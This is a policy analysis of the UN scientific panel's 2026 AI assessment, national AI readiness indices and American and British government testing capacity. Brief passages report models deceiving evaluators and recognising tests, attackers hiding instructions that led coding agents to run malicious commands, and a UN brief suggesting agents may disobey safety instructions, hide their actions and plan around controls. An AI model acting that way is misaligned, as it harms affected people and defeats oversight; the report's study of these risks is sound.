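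The panel then gives six reasons why measurement has not kept up. Four are familiar from British and American testing: models may have memorised the answers, tests become too easy, models can deceive evaluators, and models can recognise when they are being tested. The fifth is that testers have few good methods for assessing how agents act through tools and alongside other agents. The sixth is that companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. This is less true of Britain than of most countries, because its government runs its own tests before release, though UK AISI still needs the companies to give it access.

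The concentration of AI development is easier to measure. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies produced 91% of the total. These numbers come from Stanford University's AI Index and depend on which models its compilers consider notable. The panel takes its figures on computing power from a study by Pilz and colleagues, in which the United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Because the study covers only known clusters, it would understate the computing power of a country that hid its own.

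The panel then argues that a country can have access to AI without any influence over how companies build it. Citing the UN's trade and development agency, it reports that 118 countries do not take part in major discussions of AI governance. But in *Governing AI for Humanity*, an earlier UN expert report, 118 is only the number of countries that belonged to none of seven selected initiatives outside the UN. The count excludes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, which some of the 118 may well have helped to negotiate.

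The panel also has some good evidence that access does not guarantee benefit. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave guided hints improved it by 127%. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, an effect that the tutoring version reduced. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved patients' sight because an existing care network could treat them. A tool's safety can also depend on the language it is used in. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

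The panel calls AI agents a "step change" for governance, because existing institutions expect a person to approve what software does. An agent can cause harm without any identifiable person involved. The panel cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which attackers hid instructions in material that widely used coding agents read. The attackers' highest success rate at getting agents to run malicious commands was 84%. Adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically help. The panel suggests assigning people to decisions that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or require ethical judgement, and to work that software cannot yet check. It also notes that nobody has turned human oversight into a requirement that a regulator could measure.

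The panel reports that later training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive and that prompting can add 27%. Both figures come from UK AISI's study in *Science*, where the 27% was a gain of little more than two points on a 100-point scale. The panel worries more broadly that people will find it harder to tell true from false. It cites the security firm Recorded Future, which counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. The count shows that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't measure whether the deepfakes changed many votes.

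On human rights, the panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. State media may therefore influence chatbots through their training data, including chatbots used abroad. On children, the panel repeats UNICEF's survey estimate for sexualised deepfakes and adds that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The charity's figure includes only material its analysts examined, so the true number is probably much higher.

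### What the panel could not conclude

The United Nations lists several subjects on which the panel could not draw confident conclusions.

| Subject | What the evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Gains on well-defined tasks | Whether they add up across an economy |
| Jobs | Economies have created new work in the past | Whether new work will be plentiful and good |
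| Biological and chemical misuse | AI lowers the expertise needed | How great the danger is in practice |
| Environment | Rising use of energy, water and minerals | The total effect, for lack of standard measurements |
| Governance | Many instruments are in use | Whether they work |
| Society | Some users have come to harm | How such harms affect trust and civic life |

Published forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Goldman Sachs projects a 7% rise in global output over the same period. The two figures are not directly comparable, because output can also grow when firms invest more. In a more extreme scenario by Korinek and Suh, full automation raises output about tenfold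 while wages fall sharply.

The panel uses a large survey by Karger and colleagues as a middle estimate, with a median forecast of about 1.2% a year by 2030 for the United States. The assessment's main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to total factor productivity. If so, AI would raise productivity by about 6% in five years, more than eight times Acemoglu's upper limit for ten years. But a footnote describes the same 1.2% as total factor productivity growth, which would include gains from every other cause. In that case, the two forecasts may not conflict.

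In its findings, the panel treats the conflicting American and Danish employment studies as evidence that institutions shape the outcome, although the studies measured different things. The evidence better supports the panel's more careful statement, later in its list of gaps, that current research allows no clear conclusion about jobs.

The panel accepts that AI increasingly lowers the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but admits that it does not know how large the resulting risk is or under what conditions someone could cause a pandemic. People often merge the claim about expertise with claims about the risk. UK AISI's finding that AI helps novices write laboratory instructions supports the claim about expertise, but it cannot settle how large the risk is or what would make a pandemic possible.

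### More than 40 types of instrument

The panel reports that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist, ranging from binding laws to technical standards, codes of ethics and companies' voluntary commitments. It finds that these instruments are fragmented, operate mostly at the company level and rarely measure real-world effectiveness. To support this, it cites a database of risk-reduction measures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an index of AI governance by Zeng and colleagues. The panel also made its own inventory, but the report does not include it, so outsiders cannot check how the panel defined the categories.

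The number is a poor measure of how much regulation exists. If incident reporting counts as one type, for example, it could cover dozens of national laws. The executive summary makes this less clear by referring to "dozens of distinct governance instruments".

The more important finding is that some instruments have no measurement tools and others measure only inputs. If a law requires companies to test their hiring software for bias, a regulator can easily count the companies that run the test and, with more work, those that change their software afterwards. Neither count shows whether employers reject fewer applicants unfairly. To find that out, researchers would need hiring records from before and after the law took effect, both from firms it covers and from similar firms it does not. Few governments collect such data, and companies have little reason to volunteer it.

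The panel warns that governance may become "symbolic" without such measurement. This concern is reasonable, but a rule can work even if nobody has measured its effect. Many rules are also too new to judge, and some, such as the EU's postponed requirements for high-risk AI systems, do not apply yet. The finding is a good reason to collect baseline data now, before the rules take effect, but not to drop them. The panel says it plans a separate brief on governance instruments and how well governments evaluate them.

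### How strong the evidence is

The panel reviewed existing research and did not test models or gather its own data. In the UN's launch statement, Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". That description is too strong, because the panel can compare studies and reject weak ones but can't verify a company's result without access to the company's model.

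The assessment's sources vary widely in quality. The Turkish experiment used random assignment and appeared in a leading journal. The panel also reports that an AI health assistant reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". Its source is a trade magazine article about a product of the Russian company Sber, and the panel's text names neither the company nor the country. The claim that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code is based on a blog post by Google's chief executive, so it probably describes only Google. The case study on cyberattacks relies heavily on Anthropic and Mozilla, which worked together to find flaws in Firefox. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. That count is still informative because Mozilla had to repair real faults.

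The assessment also shows signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives the original finding, which is that about 60% of American employment was in jobs that were new compared with 1940. One passage reports that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, while another makes a similar claim only about pornographic deepfakes. These mistakes do not affect the main argument, but they are a reason to check any figure against the original study before quoting it.

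The panel also depends on earlier reviews, citing the second *International AI Safety Report* and one of its updates eight times. These citations are a small share of its 386 references, but they support some of its central claims, such as the evidence dilemma and the warning that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio also leads both bodies. Agreement between the two reports about frontier risks should therefore not count as two independent findings. The overlap matters much less for education, languages and human rights, where the panel uses mostly different research.

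The assessment's benchmark scores stop in April or May 2026 (the chart's titles give both dates). The panel's main example of models breaking safety instructions came from laboratories, but by the end of July, agents in UK AISI's tests had acted against real people and organisations. The findings on capabilities therefore became dated within weeks. Those on unequal infrastructure and neglected languages should stay current for longer, because countries cannot build data centres or collect good language data that quickly.

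### Arguments about independence and breadth

A week after the report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel had not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel can cite its members' promises and the fact that it does not need UN approval. Its listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, none of which is an AI company. But the report gives each member's country without their employer or financial interests, so readers cannot judge who might gain from a finding. The panel also starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for AI risks, and later calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between companies and governments. The premise may be right, but an independent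 body should argue for it and compare the alternatives.

Other critics object to how the panel assigns responsibility. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording leaves out the people who build and train the systems, and that governments could repeat the omission in policies based on the report. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, says that a few private corporations benefit most, and that the panel hides this by comparing countries.

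Both make a fair point about the language. But the panel does state that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and it names dominant suppliers such as Nvidia. It also identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm to the information ecosystem, in a passage that Salvaggio praises. But its remedies, such as training programmes and AI literacy, would help countries to use AI while doing little to reduce the power of the companies it describes. The ban on prescribing policy may explain some of this caution, although the panel does not always observe it. For example, it writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

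Covering seven fields in under 60 pages also limits the report's depth. Biological misuse gets only a few sentences, and a health ministry worried about it would learn much more from the *International AI Safety Report*. The argument for breadth is partly political. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote before publication that scientific panels lose authority unless they balance credibility with political legitimacy (Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). A report on frontier risks alone would have had limited use for a government whose immediate problem is a medical chatbot that mistranslates. The panel also covers environmental damage and privacy, which the second *International AI Safety Report* mostly left out.

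### From Geneva to Bridgetown

At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The panel is not allowed to give such advice. Delegates had five days after the launch to study the findings before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva on 6 July. More than 30 panel members planned to attend.

The United Nations planned the two-day meeting around discussions in smaller groups, with up to two running at once. A government and a participant from outside government would co-chair each discussion, and panel members might open it with a short introduction. One group of topics covered human rights, transparency and human oversight. This format suits an exchange of views better than a negotiation, and it is unclear what governments did with the findings afterwards. The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes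 into account and to accept new tasks from member states, so governments can influence which questions it studies but not what it concludes.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also published thematic briefs on more specific subjects. The first, in September, examined the Hugging Face breach and offered two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem they know how to fix. The more serious one is that the way companies now train agents may give them goals that nobody intended, and that agents may deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better network controls would contain some failures without removing the cause, and future agents might plan around those controls. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. It suggested borrowing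 incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from aviation and medicine, but warned that these may not be enough for more capable agents.

The second brief, on what countries need to benefit from AI, appeared in late November, just before a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, adapting open models and building new ones. A country can produce a useful language model at modest cost from an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Of these investments, data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least money.

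According to Xinhua, the panel added that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" in this way. They can avoid some risks, such as dependence on a foreign supplier who might withdraw access, but not cyberattacks, because a hospital that uses only a small local model can still be attacked by someone else's frontier agent. The Preliminary Report was blunter about open-weight models, whose developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse after release.

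Testing AI systems in a country's own languages is perhaps the most practical suggestion for governments with little money. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, notes that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It describes evaluation sets, developed with native speakers, that let a country check how a system performs in its own languages. Such a test requires people who can design it and an institution that will act on the result, but not a frontier laboratory or a large computing centre. Figures on computing power or the number of people trained would not show whether a country has those people or that institution.

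## Indices and country reviews of readiness for AI

Official bodies have two main ways of judging whether a country has the people and institutions to manage AI. One is a composite index, which combines statistics such as internet use and research spending into a single score for each country. The other is a country review, in which officials and local experts answer a long questionnaire about their own laws, institutions and skills and discuss the results. A minister can use an index to compare 170 countries quickly, but not to learn why a country scored badly. A review can explain the weakness, although its findings cannot be used to rank countries.

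### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies, as of 2023, on how prepared they are to adopt AI. The fund introduced the index in the same paper as its estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI. The IMF's note *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* sets out the method and lists 29 indicators from eight institutions, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Indicators | Examples |
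|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, landlines, price of internet access, postal reliability |
| Human capital and labour market | 11 | Schooling, digital skills, science graduates, wage flexibility, social protection |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, private credit, tariffs, movement of capital and people |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Adaptability of the law to digital business; government effectiveness and accountability |

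The indicators have different units, so the IMF first rescales each one to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The score is (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where x is the country's own figure and the lowest and highest figures come from the full sample. Suppose internet users range from 10 per 100 people in the least connected country to 100 in the most connected. A country with 64 gets (64 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.6. If the least connected country later reaches 28, the same country drops to (64 − 28) / (100 − 28), or 0.5, even though its own figure hasn't changed. The scores are therefore relative, and a score of 1 means only that no other country did better.

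The IMF then averages the indicators within each dimension and averages the four dimensions. Because the dimensions contain different numbers of indicators, the indicators have unequal weights. If each item on the IMF's list counts once, landlines are one of ten indicators in their dimension and make up 2.5% of the total score, while the adaptability of the law is one of two in the regulation dimension and makes up 12.5%. The adaptability indicator is a survey of opinions, and the IMF's link for it leads to World Economic Forum data from 2017 to 2019, so an eighth of a country's score seems to depend on opinions of its laws that predate ChatGPT. Neither of the two regulation indicators is specifically about AI.

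Missing data are another weakness. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, Uzbekistan and Somalia, because they had less than a quarter of the data for at least one dimension. A country with just over a quarter keeps its score, so in digital infrastructure three of the ten indicators are enough.

Scores on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index rise with income. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026). Singapore is near the top at 0.80. Denmark scores 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and Bangladesh 0.38, according to *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, an article on the Indian government portal IndiaAI.

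The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, because ten of the indicators measure perceptions. It recommends using the scores to find areas for improvement, and warns that nobody yet knows for certain which institutions an economy needs for widespread AI adoption. Some still cite ranks, including IndiaAI, which gave India's rank (72nd) before its score (0.49).

### How weights change the order

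A small change in the IMF's weights can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, country A scores 0.65 in each of infrastructure, human capital and innovation but 0.45 in regulation, while country B scores 0.55 in each of the first three and 0.70 in regulation. With the IMF's equal weights, A leads by 0.60 to 0.59.

Now let regulation have weight w, and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. The scores become

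A = 0.65(1 − w) + 0.45w = 0.65 − 0.20w

B = 0.55(1 − w) + 0.70w = 0.55 + 0.15w

The countries tie when w is 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%. A is ahead at the IMF's 25%, and B leads by 0.61 to 0.57 at 40%. Someone who cares mostly about adopting AI quickly could defend 25%, while someone who cares mostly about supervising it could defend 40%, and statistics can't settle which of them is right.

The IMF checked its weights with principal component analysis and reports equivalent results. This technique derives weights from the data by finding the combination of indicators that best captures the differences between countries. The agreement mainly shows that the indicators rise and fall together. Countries with good internet access also tend to have good schools and effective governments, so most sensible weights give a similar order overall. Different weights can still change the order of countries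 that have close scores or that do well on some indicators and poorly on others.

### UNCTAD, the World Bank and Oxford Insights

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) publishes an index of readiness for frontier technologies in general, covering 170 countries. It combines skills, research, industrial capacity, access to finance and use of information and communications technology (ICT), and has no component for law or regulation. In UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), the United States comes first, followed by Sweden and the United Kingdom. China is first in research and third in finance but 101st in ICT. UNCTAD recommends looking at scores instead of ranks, since a difference in rank may not reflect the difference in capacity. It also warns against comparing ranks with those from earlier years, because the data and weights have changed.

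The two indices are not fully independent, because one of the IMF's indicators is UNCTAD's own measure of frontier technology readiness.

World Bank researchers have reused the IMF's scores to find countries that score higher than the structure of their economies predicts. This is a fairer comparison for a poor country, which learns more from a similar economy that has done well than from Singapore. However, any flaw in the IMF's data also affects these results, so a country may appear to overperform only because an old survey rated it too highly.

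The French development agency AFD (2026) has an index aimed at investors as well as governments. It sorts countries into four stages, from "emerging potential" below 26 points to "global leaders" at 76 or more. The labels are easy to remember, but they put countries with 50 and 51 points in different stages.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the most detailed of these rankings. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), assesses how far governments can use AI to benefit the public. It covers 195 countries with 69 indicators in six "pillars": policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Unlike the IMF and UNCTAD, Oxford Insights looks at AI policies and rules directly.

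| | IMF | UNCTAD | Oxford Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 174 | 170 | 195 |
| Subject | Adopting AI | Frontier technologies | Using AI for public benefit |
| Rules specific to AI | No | No | Yes |
| China's rank | 31st | 21st | 8th |
| India's rank | 72nd | 36th | 27th |

China's low rank in the IMF's index has little to do with its ability to build AI. Many of the indicators are rates per person, and others measure free movement of capital or how accountable a government is to its citizens. Iida and colleagues say even eighth place is probably too low for China, since they find it hard to get information on Chinese government projects from outside the country.

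Oxford Insights corrected its 2025 Government AI Readiness Index within weeks of publishing it. The December version ranked China 6th, Taiwan 26th and the Philippines 49th (Cruz, 2025), while the January version ranks them 8th, 31st and 43rd. The Philippines' governance score rose from 70.84 (Context.ph, 2026) to 83.34. If a processing error can move a score by 12 points, governments should not treat a rise of a few places as good evidence of progress. The corrected text still says the Philippines rose seven places, although its new rank implies a rise of thirteen.

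Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars and measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, according to *Data Critique*, a page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th in the same year that Oxford Insights changed what the index measured, along with its indicators and pillars. Some of the rise may be real, but the rankings cannot show how much.

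Oxford's rankings also depend on how it weights the six pillars. Britain's pillars average 80.9, but its weighted total is 77.75. With equal weights, Denmark would rank fifth instead of eleventh, and China twelfth instead of eighth.

### UNESCO's country reviews

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to help them carry it out. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that staff turned the Recommendation's broad themes into concrete indicators, with guidance from outside experts. The questionnaire has five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural.

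A review usually starts with a public launch that brings together ministries, universities, companies and civil society. UNESCO and the country divide the work, and a local team or consultancy may do much of it. In Ukraine, UNESCO worked with a consulting group, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. The team collects laws, statistics and the views of local experts, and its answers to the questionnaire become the first part of the country report. In UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), that part describes the country's laws and institutions. Participants then discuss the findings, and the published report goes into UNESCO's online observatory.

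When UNESCO published the method, it planned to support more than 50 countries (ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*). New reviews are still coming out. Bangladesh's report appeared in November 2025 (UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025)), and Laos launched its own at a national workshop in January 2026 (UNESCO (2026)). Kazakhstan began a review in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

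Cambodia's review gives details that an index leaves out. Oxford Insights ranks the country 118th and gives it 19.5 out of 100 for policy capacity, from which a minister could conclude only that policy is weak. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) finds that the country has no final national AI strategy and that responsibility is split between institutions. It also reports that Cambodia takes an active part in talks on AI governance within ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and is preparing legislation on personal data and cybersecurity as well as guidelines on AI ethics. From this, the minister can see what needs to be finished and that somebody needs to coordinate it. The review praises the work under way, but the legislation will not protect anyone until it passes.

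Governments help review their own readiness, which may make the reviews too favorable. UNESCO assessed El Salvador in cooperation with the country's own National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes the country as a regional leader in readiness indicators with strong legal structures. Oxford Insights' index ranks it 104th globally, behind 12 other countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and gives it 12 out of 100 for policy capacity. The index may be wrong, since Iida and colleagues also name El Salvador as one of the few countries in the region with an AI law. But the two assessments differ enough that an outside reviewer should check how officials apply that law.

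It is hard to tell how much a review changes policy. Chile has updated its AI strategy since its 2023 report, but Colombia, Peru and Uruguay have also launched new versions of theirs, so Chile might have done so anyway. Ghana launched its review partly to inform a forthcoming strategy (CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*). UNESCO expects periodic updates to the reports as the technology changes, according to the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (Latin American AI Index). The updates could be more informative than the first reports if they showed which recommendations each government had carried out.

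### What readiness scores measure

The most detailed critique of the indices is *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) by Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires. It compares seven indices and finds that the average correlation between two of them is only 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Estonia ranked 5th in the IMF's index and 32nd in the media company Tortoise's index, which concentrates on commercial AI. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart.

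Indices of different subjects, such as AI start-ups and human rights, should give different results. Differences between indices on the same subject are a greater concern. Six of the seven indices include measures of innovation and research, and the average correlation between these measures was just 0.58.

Agreement between indices doesn't prove that they are accurate either. The IMF's index and the 2023 edition of Oxford's had a correlation of 0.93, but both may largely measure general development. Levy Yeyati found that income per person, together with whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean, accounted for 43% of the variation in the IMF's scores and 39% in Oxford's. A doubling of income was associated with a score about five points higher, out of 100, on each index. However, his comparison of regions lists 58 Latin American and Caribbean countries for Oxford's index, though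 the region has only 33 states, so the data seem to contain duplicates. If the data used in the regressions also contain duplicates, these estimates are less certain than they look.

The designers can reply that wealth helps countries pay for data centres, universities and regulators, so it would be strange for an index to ignore income. UNCTAD also stresses that some countries rank higher for technology readiness than for income per person: India by 76 places, China and the Philippines by 49 each, and Brazil by 41. But all four have large populations, and UNCTAD's research component uses publications and patents, which large countries produce more of. Some of the gap may therefore be due to size rather than policy.

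Switzerland scores 39 for policy capacity in Oxford's index, while Nigeria scores 80.5 and Egypt and Serbia score 100, level with Britain and Australia. It's hard to believe that the Swiss civil service is so much less able to carry out a policy, so the score probably depends heavily on whether a government has published an AI strategy, which is easier to count than enforcement. A strategy doesn't guarantee supervision, as Oxford's own findings show: in sub-Saharan Africa, 29 countries have an AI strategy in place or under development, 13 have committed to monitoring risks, and only four have a detailed method for assessing them.

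Governments can also adopt policies mainly to raise their index scores. Levy Yeyati calls this "investing for the index" and cites Saudi Arabia, whose strategy included a target of ranking among the world's top 15 countries in AI. He also reports, on anecdotal evidence, that some Latin American governments published strategies in English so that index compilers would notice them, though they had almost no money to carry them out. Oxford Insights invites governments to send evidence of their work, which helps to correct omissions but favours countries with staff to prepare a submission. The company also advises governments, so it may be ranking its own clients.

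Oxford Insights has partly answered this criticism by broadening its index to include separate scores for governance and resilience, which makes weak protection easier to see in countries that have a strategy. Chile, for example, scores 92.5 for policy capacity but 53.5 for governance. The index also counts both binding laws and voluntary programmes, on the grounds that governments can reach similar goals in different ways. This is fair to different political systems, but voluntary codes and enforceable laws do not protect citizens equally.

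Levy Yeyati would go further and let countries choose some of the indicators to suit their priorities, alongside a common core. He argues that existing indices miss innovation in informal and mobile-first economies. For example, a country that went straight to mobile phones loses points on the IMF's landline indicator. However, it can lose at most 0.025 on the IMF's scale, so this alone cannot explain why low-income countries score 0.36 lower than advanced ones. Letting countries choose indicators would also make it easier for them to pick flattering ones. He acknowledges, in discussing UNESCO's method, that countries become harder to compare as assessments reflect local conditions more closely.

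These indices do not show whether a high score leads to better results. UNCTAD reports that its index correlates with the number of AI publications, but the index includes AI publications, so some correlation was inevitable. The IMF checked its weighting and source data, but its note describes no test against later outcomes. Researchers could run one by testing whether the 2023 scores predict how many firms use AI in 2026 better than income alone does. Testing whether the scores predict good governance would be harder, because few countries collect comparable figures on how often AI systems harm people or how often regulators act.

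### Countries outside the governance talks

The United Nations more simply checks whether a country takes part in international discussions of AI at all. The 118 countries that the UN scientific panel counted as outside the main discussions took part in none of the seven initiatives that the United Nations had checked in 2024: the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the seven G7 members took part in all of them, and no other country could have, because one was the G7's own statement.

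| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The regional differences are too large to be an accident of the sample, although the UN left out regional initiatives. The figure was out of date by the time the UN panel repeated it in July 2026. That month's Global Dialogue in Geneva was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Ten days later, 29 countries, including 10 in Africa and 12 in Asia, signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish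 the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

Membership may also start to reflect alliances more than exclusion, since a country that joins only one group may have chosen to. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the US State Department had drafted, but not yet sent, a letter warning the 35 signatories of its own AI statement against "duplicative initiatives". Signing declarations does not show that a government employs anyone who can test a model.

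The panel also gives a United Nations figure that relates more directly to domestic capacity, which is that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Oxford's count of 29 in sub-Saharan Africa includes strategies that governments are still writing, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

### Adopting AI and supervising it

A country can be very good at using AI and still be unable to supervise the most capable models. Firms and public offices need internet access, skilled workers, usable data and money to adopt AI. A government supervising the most capable models needs specialists who can bring out their dangerous abilities, access to the models, enough computing power to test them, and a way to act on the results. None of the IMF's 29 indicators directly measures any of these last four. The IMF accurately describes its index as a measure of preparedness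 to adopt AI, but readers who see only the word "preparedness" may assume that it also covers supervision.

The IMF's index would not measure membership of the international network of testing institutes, which is a step towards supervising AI. Denmark has one of the index's highest scores, slightly above that of the United States, but belongs to the network only through the European Union. Kenya is a member in its own right, although Oxford Insights ranks it 68th overall and gives it 39 for AI infrastructure. Membership does not prove that Kenya can test a frontier model.

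Oxford's resilience pillar comes closer, because it includes monitoring new risks to national safety and security. The United Arab Emirates has the world's second-highest score for public sector adoption, at 97, but only 43 for resilience. Thailand scores 86 for adoption and 37 for resilience. These gaps suggest that governments can put AI into public services much faster than they prepare for its risks. But resilience also covers social, economic and environmental challenges, and some results are odd. Libya, at 48, scores higher than the Emirates. Denmark, at 90, is ahead of Britain, at 83, though Britain has one of the few institutes that regularly test frontier models before release.

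Newer indices deal with AI policy more directly than older ones that include landlines and tariffs. The OECD has built one from 28 AI-specific indicators of how far its members have carried out its recommendation on AI. Slides from an IMF forum present a "Responsible AI Readiness Index" that includes national AI regulation, standards and skills. Still, a regulator would learn more about whether it could supervise a frontier model by trying to test one, perhaps with help from an institute that has done it before, and recording where it got stuck.

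## Whether governments have the staff, access and powers to act

Budgets, laws and lawmakers' letters show a government's capacity more directly than an index does. To control a dangerous model, a government needs the legal power to act, and it has to obtain the model, test it and tell the people who need to know. By late 2026 the United States had early access to most leading models and had forced two of them offline within hours, but apparently without much help from its own testers. Britain's testing institute had far more money but no power to stop a release. The European Union had the clearest legal powers, but it was uncertain whether it had used them.

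### American access, money and staff

The American centre, called CAISI until the autumn, gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the new agreements let officials test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

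The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, and other agencies hold much of the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking. It therefore oversees a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with staff from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. A chemist who has worked on nerve agents can judge a model's answers about them much better than a software engineer can, and a small centre could not easily hire a specialist for each subject.

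A company can still decline to take part, and the government has not published the terms. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the centre's work said in July that testing continued, which suggests that the agreements had not lapsed.

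Money limits the centre more than access does. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings this year's American figure to $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff, so it has nearly twice as much money per employee for things such as computing and grants.

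The centre has some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but it has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took on the job as well, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

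Members of Congress have proposed to strengthen the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million and require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. Legal status would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but neither more money nor a permanent director would oblige a company or a cabinet secretary to act on the testers' findings.

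### The reported halt to publication

In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that its reports helped American researchers and warned businesses about flaws in Chinese models. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

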